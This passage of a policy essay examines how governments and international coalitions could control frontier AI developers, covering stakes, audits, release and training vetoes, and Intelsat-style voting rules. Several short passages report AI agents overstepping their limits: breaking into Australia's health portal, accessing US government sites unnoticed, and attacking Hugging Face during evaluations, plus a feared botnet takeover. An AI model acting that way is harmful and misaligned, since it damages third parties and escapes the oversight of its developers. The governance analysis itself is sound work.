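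Some evidence suggests that officials already think like investors. Ely Sandler, a researcher at Harvard University, writes in *State Capitalism in America* that US departments have bought stakes in companies while promising to use state power to make those stakes more valuable. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the government paid $8.9 billion for a stake in the chipmaker Intel that reached $61 billion in value before falling to about $41 billion. Swings of that size could tempt a government to time its announcements or rules to suit the share price.

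Developers could use the arrangement too. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says Altman's offer may be a way to befriend Trump or win government contracts. Giving away 5% of a company would be a good bargain if it led to gentler regulation. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, warns that government shareholding could protect established and well-connected companies. If companies that donated shares got better treatment, a smaller developer with no shares worth donating would be at a disadvantage.

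The usual remedy is a fund whose managers work separately from the officials who regulate AI and buy it for the government. Kalash's version, which caps or suspends the votes attached to the fund's shares, would stop a president from using them to influence a model's output. The managers should also have no advance knowledge of regulators' decisions. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried that the government might face charges of insider trading. The government's existing stakes lack this separation. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer.

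Separate managers cannot remove the government's interest in high share prices, because the money still goes to the budget or to voters. Spreading the investments would reduce that interest. OpenAI's proposed fund would also invest in companies outside the AI industry, so a fall in one developer's shares would matter less. But to diversify, a fund would have to sell some of its shares in the developers, along with any votes they carried.

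A fund without votes is therefore the safer choice for sharing wealth, and could start with a small donation. It would not change who holds the developer's other six powers. Public control requires votes, and the rules for choosing who casts them matter more than the size of the stake. A smaller holding with a legally guaranteed veto over dangerous releases could give the public more control over safety than half of the shares in a company where somebody else picks the directors.

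None of the American plans would pay people in other countries. The Sanders bill would pay only people in the United States, and it would halve the stakes of foreign investors, including an Abu Dhabi state fund that helped lead OpenAI's March funding round. The villager in Azerbaijan would receive nothing despite bearing the risk. If the same $70 billion stake belonged to everyone on Earth, each person's part would be worth less than $9. A vote might matter more to people abroad than that sum. Bostrom mentions that a fund controlled by the United Nations could hold shares for them, though somebody would first have to buy or donate the shares.

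## Could a national government take control?

A government can take decisions away from a developer without owning shares in it. It can inspect the company, forbid or order certain actions, or take it over. The United States used or threatened several of these measures in 2026, mostly without a law written for the purpose.

| Means | What the state decides | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
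| Audits and embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, though it may learn whether the company's claims are true | All seven powers |
| Power to block a release | Whether and when customers get a model | The weights, the specification, training and internal use |
| Power to block training | Whether a more capable model may exist | Its existing models, and the choice of what to build within the limits |
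| Directed contracts | What the government's own version must do | Its other business, and the right to refuse at a price |
| Emergency orders | What the company must supply or withdraw | Ownership, and every decision the order does not cover |
| Full nationalisation | Everything | Nothing, though its owners could claim compensation |

### Audits and embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with continuing access to its systems, whereas an auditor checks the company from time to time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators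 sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can penalise the bank, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the companies' permission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports would be hard to game, since Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another for its own use.

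Even so, outsiders have found things that developers missed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how researchers at Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed. In August, OpenAI learned that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system in June, but it told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Inspection therefore works best with a legal duty to report incidents quickly.

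The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, contains no such duty. Some commentators refer separately to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but that is the accord's subtitle, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* shows. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

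- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and share the findings only with its own board.

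According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. Anthropic recommends that federal law also require these developers to engage independent evaluators regularly.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a middle option between private audits and a state regulator. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball would certify whole companies instead of individual models because models change almost weekly.

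Joining would be optional, so a developer that expected to fail could stay out. The legal protection would also take a remedy away from people harmed by a misused model. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed every safety rule.

### The power to block a release

A government that wants to block dangerous releases needs someone to test models first. In the United States, the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, which show what a model could do if someone got around its protections.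 The agreements are voluntary, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By the start of August, officials had finished a framework for evaluating the models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is voluntary and confidential, and that neither side has to publish results or say whether a company took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell which standards Astra met.

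The secrecy was deliberate. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

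CAISI had been more open, publishing its assessments until June, when officials told it to stop while they carried out Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In April, the White House had asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign just days after he started work. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

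The administration came closest to a binding veto by using export controls. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with them. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners may receive, but here American customers lost access too. Anthropic kept the weights and could still decide what to train next, but the government had shown that it could cut off all users' access to a leading model.

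A law could replace this kind of improvisation with a stated threshold. According to *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a draft bill that Anthropic supports would have regulators block a model if it risked killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a limit on one regulatory power does not make smaller disasters lawful. But a model that caused thousands of minor accidents might never reach the threshold, and the victims would have to rely on lawsuits.

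### The power to block training

A veto over releases cannot prevent harm from a model that a developer is still testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in OpenAI's evaluations. In his September essay, Amodei said this attack was one of his two reasons for calling for slower progress. The other was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

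The essay proposed that companies in democratic countries first accept embedded evaluators, then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. He argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them to improve alignment.

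On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined a law. It would have five elements:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test and audit models.
3. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
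4. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
5. An agency could stop a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The second and fifth elements would let officials block training and internal use as well as release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the grounds differ. Under the second, officials would act against a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and Mynavi News adds that they would have to follow a clear procedure. Under the fifth, an agency such as CAISI would set thresholds in advance and could block a model even if nobody had shown an immediate danger. Amodei does not propose values for the thresholds.

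This proposal would give a government more authority than any other current proposal from a developer. Officials could veto the next model, but they could not rewrite a company's specification, take its profits or order it to build something. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of the plan, but Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

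The conservative opinion site Hot Air considers the plan an attempt to restrain Anthropic's competitors. It argues that the only people qualified to audit a developer belong to a safety movement that Anthropic and its associates built and funded. It offers little evidence that these auditors would favour Anthropic. But experts are few, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient. Amodei would allow the government to employ evaluators directly, which would help, as would limits on the jobs they could take afterwards.

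Hot Air also objects to a sample bill from Anthropic that would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That is about 1% of what today's frontier models use and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so the law could burden smaller companies. But even this lower threshold might miss some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3.2 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

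A more serious problem is that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. A 90-day wait that delayed the next American model by the full 90 days would use up more than 40% of the average seven-month lead over Chinese models, and each much stronger model could face another wait. The real loss would be smaller, because developers could continue other work during the wait. Amodei also wants to tighten controls on chip exports and limit China's remote access to data centres. These measures might preserve the lead, though Chinese developers could make better use of the chips they have.

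The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's long-term plan put international coordination first. A country that has built a licensing agency and trained inspectors would have something concrete to offer in negotiations. It would also learn whether the controls work before relying on another country to adopt them.

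### Contracts and emergency orders

A government that is a large customer can sometimes get a developer to do something it does not want to do, which a veto cannot. It can pay for a special version of a model and specify how that version should behave. The company can in principle decline, but declining can be costly. In its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, which steered defence contractors away from its products. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales, but the company still made the decisions about its models.

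The Defense Production Act, which the department had threatened to use first, would have gone further. Governments have mostly used it to move their orders to the front of the queue for goods a company already makes. Using it to force a developer to lift its restrictions on military use would have given the state partial control over how the model behaves. If that required retraining the model, Anthropic's engineers would have had to do it, and they might have refused or resigned.

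Emergency orders make sense when a day's delay matters, for instance when a model is hacking hospitals and its developer will not switch it off. They are a poor way to govern a developer permanently. Each order covers one demand, so the company still makes most decisions. Officials can also keep adding demands without explaining what they want the company to become.

### One national project or several?

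In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his view, only a government could protect the weights from Chinese spies, and a project with a secure lead would have time to slow down for safety. He did not think this required outright nationalisation, because developers might work with the state much as large defence contractors do.

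Events have supported part of his forecast. Officials now treat frontier models as a matter of national security, and Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. But the developers are still separate companies, and the government influences them through requests, contracts and export controls.

Ackerman's call for nationalisation in October 2026 starts from distrust of the owners. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs should not control it. He writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the people in AI companies are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to attract investors. This is a good argument for inspection but a weaker one for state ownership, because the government has been secretive too. A nationalised developer that worked under military secrecy could be even harder for the public to examine.

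Nationalisation would also be expensive and might not give the state a working developer. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at its offer price. The state would get the weights, code and contracts for computing power, but it could not force researchers to stay, just as OpenAI's board could not in 2023.

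Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for merging projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They considered three effects:

- **Racing:** a merger would end the race between Western developers, but might make China race harder.
- **Security:** a single project could get more help from the state and would have fewer sites to guard, but it would also be a more attractive target.
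- **Concentration of power:** a merger would remove the competitors that limit what any one project can do.

They were very unsure whether a merger would be good overall, but tentatively guessed it would be bad because of the third effect.

Later events strengthen that concern. Having several independent developers gives customers, employees and the government alternatives. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. A researcher who left a single national project could not join a competitor, and secrecy laws might stop them from explaining why they left.

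The strongest argument for a merger is that separate companies find it hard to slow down together. A regulator with power over all of them could solve much of that problem by imposing the same pause on each. It would not have to own any of them, and they would continue to check one another. A regulator would find it harder to protect them from foreign spies, but the state could set security standards and help companies meet them. A single project would make more sense if these measures failed, or if one developer was already so far ahead that the others no longer restrained it.

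### What was binding in 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the task force coordinates federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order of 29 September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language, and the task force's name follows that change. The order covers ordinary AI systems, so the name does not mean that superintelligence exists.

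El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the announcement gave the group no stated authority over companies and no role in enforcing the accord. The group has 120 days to write a report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under its charter, the group is reportedly meant to consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts by AI systems to bypass safeguards.

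| Federal measure | Binding on developers? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | No | Only what CAISI published before officials stopped its reports |
| June order and August framework | No | The order, but not the standards or the results |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Yes | That Anthropic suspended the models, but little of the reasoning |
| White House accord | No | The one-page text |
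| Super Intelligence Force | No | Its members, and press reports of its charter |

Only one measure in the table could compel a company, and it was among those the government explained least. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the task force, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Such a threat can make voluntary measures compulsory in practice, since a developer may submit a model for testing or sign an accord because it fears what officials will do if it refuses.

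The Cato Institute mainly objects that nobody has defined the limits of this power. The executive can stop a model without a specific statute, published reasons or fixed criteria, and a company has no clear way to appeal. A president could use a claim about safety to punish a developer for annoying him or for making a model that seemed "too woke". The institute also argues that such orders could violate the constitutional protection of free speech, because people use AI to write and speak.

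This objection is convincing, and the feud with Anthropic makes the danger more than theoretical. But it does not show that the state should have no power to block a model. The Cato Institute itself accepts that some safeguards against AI risks are important. A company that can release whatever it likes has no published criteria or appeals process either, and the people it harms cannot vote out its directors.

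### When is state control public control?

State control becomes public control when the public's representatives define what power officials have over the AI, and when people outside the executive can see how officials use that power and overrule them. Elections alone are not enough, because voters cannot judge a decision they never hear about, and the next election may be up to four years away when a president misuses control of a frontier model.

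**The legislature** would have to define the power in a statute, which should name the agency, the dangers that justify blocking a model, and the evidence the agency needs. Amodei's proposed tests cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security. The last category is too vague, because a government could use it against almost any company it disliked. The statute should also forbid officials to block a model for the opinions in its output. Congress has had proposals since at least June 2026, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft and OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, according to Khan (2026). El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

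The courts already provide some protection against a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Companies have much less protection from export controls. The 2018 law behind most of these controls exempts decisions made under it from the statute that lets judges overturn arbitrary acts by agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that is harder to win. Congress could close this gap by letting a federal court review any order that blocks a model and examine secret evidence in private.

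**Disclosure rules** would have to make decisions public without revealing dangerous details. An agency can say that a model failed a test of hacking ability without publishing the flaws it found. The public should learn which models the agency tested, which standards it used and what it decided. A committee of Congress, including members of the opposition, should see the full results. Embedded evaluators should send their findings to both the agency and the company, so that neither could hide a bad result on its own.

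If such rules had governed the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the agency would have named the threshold it believed the models had passed and published a summary of its reasons, so the public would have known why the models were unavailable. Anthropic could have asked a judge within days to lift the order. Congress would have received the evidence, and the order would have expired after, say, 30 days unless the agency justified it again. The models might still have been unavailable for several weeks.

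## Could several countries share control?

A national government that explains its decisions and obeys its courts still answers only to its own citizens, but a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. If several countries shared control, more of those people would have a say. The United States has offered to share control of a new technology at least twice before. In 1946 it proposed an international authority for atomic energy, but the plan failed. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with its allies to own a worldwide system of communications satellites, and nine years later it gave up its majority of the votes.

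### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could help someone build a weapon, and would inspect and license the rest. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. It would give them up as the last of four steps:

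1. Countries would sign a treaty that renounced atomic weapons and set punishments for violations.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of the supply.
3. It would take over dangerous plants and inspect other atomic work in every country.
4. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its know-how.

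Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union had a veto in the UN Security Council, like the other permanent members. Without it, a vote by countries that mostly sided with the United States could have exposed the Soviet Union to sanctions or war.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

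Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its bomb programme and opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have kept its weapons and learned where the Soviet mines and factories were. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

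In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet consent the plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The order of the steps gave Stalin a good reason to refuse, but it was probably not the only obstacle. He had already ordered an urgent bomb programme, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted foreign control of Soviet industry on any timetable. Still, a plan between rivals has a better chance if both sides give something up at every step, in amounts small enough that either could survive being cheated.

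### Intelsat's interim terms

Intelsat was an easier case, because its founders were allies and none of them had to disarm. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build a satellite system alone. It wanted partners because a shared system would win more goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War, and because other countries had to agree to ground stations on their territory anyway. It negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks away from the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to favour one vote per country.

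The founding agreement, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (reprinted in the UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave each member votes in proportion to its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the printed quotas add up to 100% only if it is 61%.) Later members could together receive at most 17%, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

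The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points together, so the Americans needed some European support. On a few urgent matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without a decision, so the Europeans could delay a proposal but not block it.

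The United States also ran the system from day to day through COMSAT, a private company that Congress created. COMSAT cast the American votes, managed the satellites and hired other companies to build them.

### Why Washington accepted fewer votes

The interim agreement committed its members to seek permanent terms by 1 January 1970. The permanent terms took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years after that date (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981).

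| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, never below about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or plus 8.5 after a delay on some matters | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors except three |
| Can the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition |

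The 40% limit alone would have left the United States with a veto, because the other members could never have reached two thirds without it. The second route to a decision removed that veto by letting a decision pass if all but three of the governors agreed, whatever their share of the vote. The United States therefore needed at least three allies on a board of 20 or more to block a decision. The permanent terms also created an assembly in which every country had one vote, though it mainly dealt with long-term policy and changes to the treaty.

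The United States could have refused these terms, because they needed approval from members with two thirds of the quotas. Forethought explains that it had promised in 1964 to renegotiate later, in exchange for a quick agreement that favoured it. The US government cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. The telephone company AT&T was developing medium-altitude satellites that would have served mainly rich countries. The government wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Equator, because these worked with cheaper ground stations and could reach developing countries. Once Intelsat had built that system, control mattered less to the United States.

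In 1964 both sides also expected the American technological lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted weak interim terms because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later, and the Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in a COMSAT History interview that the central issue was whether and how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". A compromise package from Japan and Australia brought a breakthrough in May 1970. In the final vote a year later, 73 of Intelsat's 79 members approved the terms and none opposed them, according to a note to Nixon's *Remarks to the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium Plenipotentiary Conference*.

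Intelsat shows that a leading country can keep a promise to give up control, even when that means losing its majority. But a country that expects an intelligence explosion would expect its lead to grow, so it would have less reason to make such a promise and more reason to break it. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to make the trade. Delay would also be more dangerous. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them, so the United States lost nothing while the talks dragged on. Three extra years of American control over satellites did little harm, but a delay that long with superintelligence could settle who governs the world.

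### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought adapts this model to AI in its draft treaty of January 2026. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The smaller democracies would ideally form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States together, as the Europeans did in the 1960s. Other countries could join later by buying a stake. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy a stake, but they would get no votes.

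The organisation would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models. It would own the models and other intellectual property, and its members would decide on deployment. Developers would keep their staff and be paid for their work, but lose most of their control over what they built. Forethought expects companies to be interested because the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford.

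Runs of that size would make the project more powerful than its competitors, which would let it slow down at dangerous moments. They would also bring AGI closer, which Forethought accepts in return for more control over when to stop and start. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, would probably reject that trade-off. Forethought also expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and doubts that governments would readily pay for one ten times larger.

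Members would also have to restrict other developers. Forethought's summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty is looser. A member could allow a training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations if the organisation approved it and could verify that the model would not learn to automate much of AI research. Runs below that limit would need no approval. By Epoch AI's estimate, training DeepSeek's V3.2 took about 1/250 of that limit. The organisation could lower the limit as methods improve, and would probably have to do so often.

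Countries that stayed out could still benefit if they obeyed the same training limit and did not attack members. They would get access to models, a promise to respect their sovereignty, and a combined 10% of the project's equity. Half of that equity would be split equally among the countries and half by population. If every country outside the nine qualified, China and India would each receive about 1% of the project's equity, and a country of ten million people about 0.03%. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

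Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be interim. Its deadline would be five years after AGI arrives, or 2045 at the latest. The treaty defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. This definition is demanding, so a system could become extremely powerful before the five years began. If the members disagreed about when AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide, but the draft does not explain who would choose the experts. It also does not explain what would happen if the members missed the deadline. The United States would have the same reason to delay as it had in the 1960s, and much more to gain.

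### The voting rule

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be offered for sale in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity and major decisions would require two-thirds of the vote, so it seems the United States would need allies to pass them.

Only countries can vote, so shares that companies hold or that nobody has bought yet would not count. Forethought leaves it unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. The American share of the vote depends on which of these shares count.

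| Shares that carry votes | Total | American share of the votes | What the United States still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10 for good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

The United States would have two thirds of the votes on its own as long as no more than 78 points counted, since its 52 points are two thirds of 78. This would be true on the first day under either reading. It would lose that position once other countries had bought more than one point of the equity for sale if the shares for good standing carried votes, or more than 11 points if they did not. Companies could buy the rest without weakening the American position, so the United States would have reason to prefer them as buyers. The timing of the sales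 is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, and the United States could probably set it alone.

The real check on the United States is the separate requirement, in Forethought's summary, that two thirds of the founders agree. The United States would need the agreement of five of the other eight founders. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand supported it, it would need only one of the four countries chosen for their place in the chip supply chain. Those four could block a decision if they all opposed it.

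The draft treaty omits this requirement and needs only two thirds of the votes for a decision, so the United States could initially make every major decision alone, including when to deploy a model or publish its weights and which countries were in good standing. It could also amend the treaty, including the promise of permanent terms. The limits on the model specification would hold only if the United States chose to respect them. The omission may be an oversight in a document that Forethought calls unfinished, but if it remained in a signed treaty, everyone else would lack their main protection.

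Another gap in both versions is that the list of major decisions doesn't include training a successor. Adopting a safety policy for AI development would take two thirds of the votes, and that policy could limit training. Within those limits, the United States alone could order the next model.

Intelsat's interim rule would be harder to get around. It counted the votes a proposal had beyond those of the largest member, so unsold shares made no difference. A rule requiring the American votes plus 7.5 points, for example, would always force the United States to win over other countries holding 7.5 points, which is half of the smaller founders' combined share. The treaty should also require the founders' consent, because a few new members that depended on Washington might buy enough shares to supply the 7.5 points. It should apply both rules to training decisions and to changes in the rules themselves.

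### Why would the United States join?

The terms are generous to the United States because Forethought thinks no plan will work without it. In return for accepting some limits, the United States would share the costs, recruit foreign researchers and get secure supplies of chips. Its allies could also apply pressure. They could stop exporting chipmaking equipment, sell it to China instead, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

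The allies have more leverage over the United States on AI than they had on satellites in the 1960s, when Europe considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. The United States depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan for AI chips, and nobody can currently replace either company. But cutting off supplies would also hurt the allies, because ASML would lose sales and most of the proposed founders rely on American military protection. Their leverage would also shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI before they acted.

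Forethought expects American leaders to join an agreement mainly to share costs if they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. If they expect an intelligence explosion, it predicts that they will offer much more for allied help and that allies will make more serious threats. Forethought believes this second situation is less likely to occur but more likely to produce an agreement. However, leaders who expect an explosion also have more to gain from winning the AI race alone. Their willingness to share control would then depend heavily on whether they could finish without Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

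Forethought argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. That also reduces what the other countries would gain. If the founders' consent is binding, they can veto the most dangerous decisions, which would be a large improvement on American control alone. If it isn't binding, they would be paying for a project in which they had only an advisory role.

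A Forethought paper tentatively calls the coalition the best feasible option, but its author has since become more hesitant, partly because commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. A coalition would also merge the Western developers' frontier work into one project, which Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed. Governments would then have to check one another, because there would no longer be separate companies doing so.

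### China's place in the coalition

Forethought would encourage China to join but assumes that the US government would not accept it as a founder. Taiwan would not be a founder either, despite its importance in making chips, because including it would make China less likely to join. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei". Intelsat's history offers some support for this approach. Taiwan's government was a member from the start. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, it withdrew in 1976 and the People's Republic of China joined the following year.

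If China joined later, it would have little power. Even if it bought all 23% of the shares on sale, it could not block a major decision, because the other shares would total 77%, well over the two thirds needed. It would also have no say in the founders' separate vote. If it stayed out but kept to the training limit, it would receive about 1% of the equity. Either way, it would have to limit its frontier developers while the United States kept a majority of the votes and half of the project's computing power.

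Stalin's government faced a similar choice in 1946. The Soviet Union was behind, and it would have had to accept controls first and trust the leading country to share later. China has less reason to accept such terms than the Soviet Union had to join Intelsat. The Soviet Union lagged in communications satellites and needed few international links, so it stayed out and launched a small rival system in 1971, without much effect on Intelsat. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average, and losing the AI race could threaten China's security.

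Leaving China out would make the coalition easier to form, but it would not end the race with China, which is the one that matters most. A fairer offer would limit both sides at the same time. For instance, the coalition could delay its largest training run while inspectors checked that China was doing the same. China could also receive a veto over changes that affected its security, even without an equal share of the profits.

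### Rules and inspections before a joint project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that countries could build gradually:

- **National regulation:** governments would require risk assessments before large training runs, better security, reports from data centres and, eventually, permission to release a model.
- **An International AI Agency:** it would check whether national rules met a common standard and help countries share research and benefits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power.
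- **A Secure Chips Agreement:** countries without rules certified by the agency could not import advanced chips.
- **An American-led partnership:** the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together, starting with a pilot project and later absorbing other projects.

The first three would leave the weights with the developers and give public bodies a say over training and release. Only the fourth resembles Forethought's project. If the partnership failed to form or worked badly, countries would still have inspectors and rules. Forethought's treaty would concentrate the work in a new organisation much earlier, so a badly designed voting rule would do more damage.

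Belfield's sequence also avoids part of Baruch's problem. The United States would regulate its own developers before asking anyone else to accept inspection, and countries that complied would receive chips immediately instead of a promise for later. But the United States and its allies would control the chip supply, and China has been under American chip controls for years. Beijing might see the agency as another way to hold China back, and respond by putting more money into its own chips.

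The plan depends on better AI continuing to need more computing power. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concludes that chips should be easier to control, but accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case. DeepSeek caught up using far fewer calculations, which is evidence of that weakness. Chip controls would probably still restrain the leading developers for a while, but would do less to stop others from following.

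Another difficulty is time, since Belfield expects the institutions to take years or even decades to build. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every few months, only the earliest measures could be ready before systems can do month-long tasks. Governments could still start with those measures now, and any later joint project would need the same inspectors.

### Every country as a member

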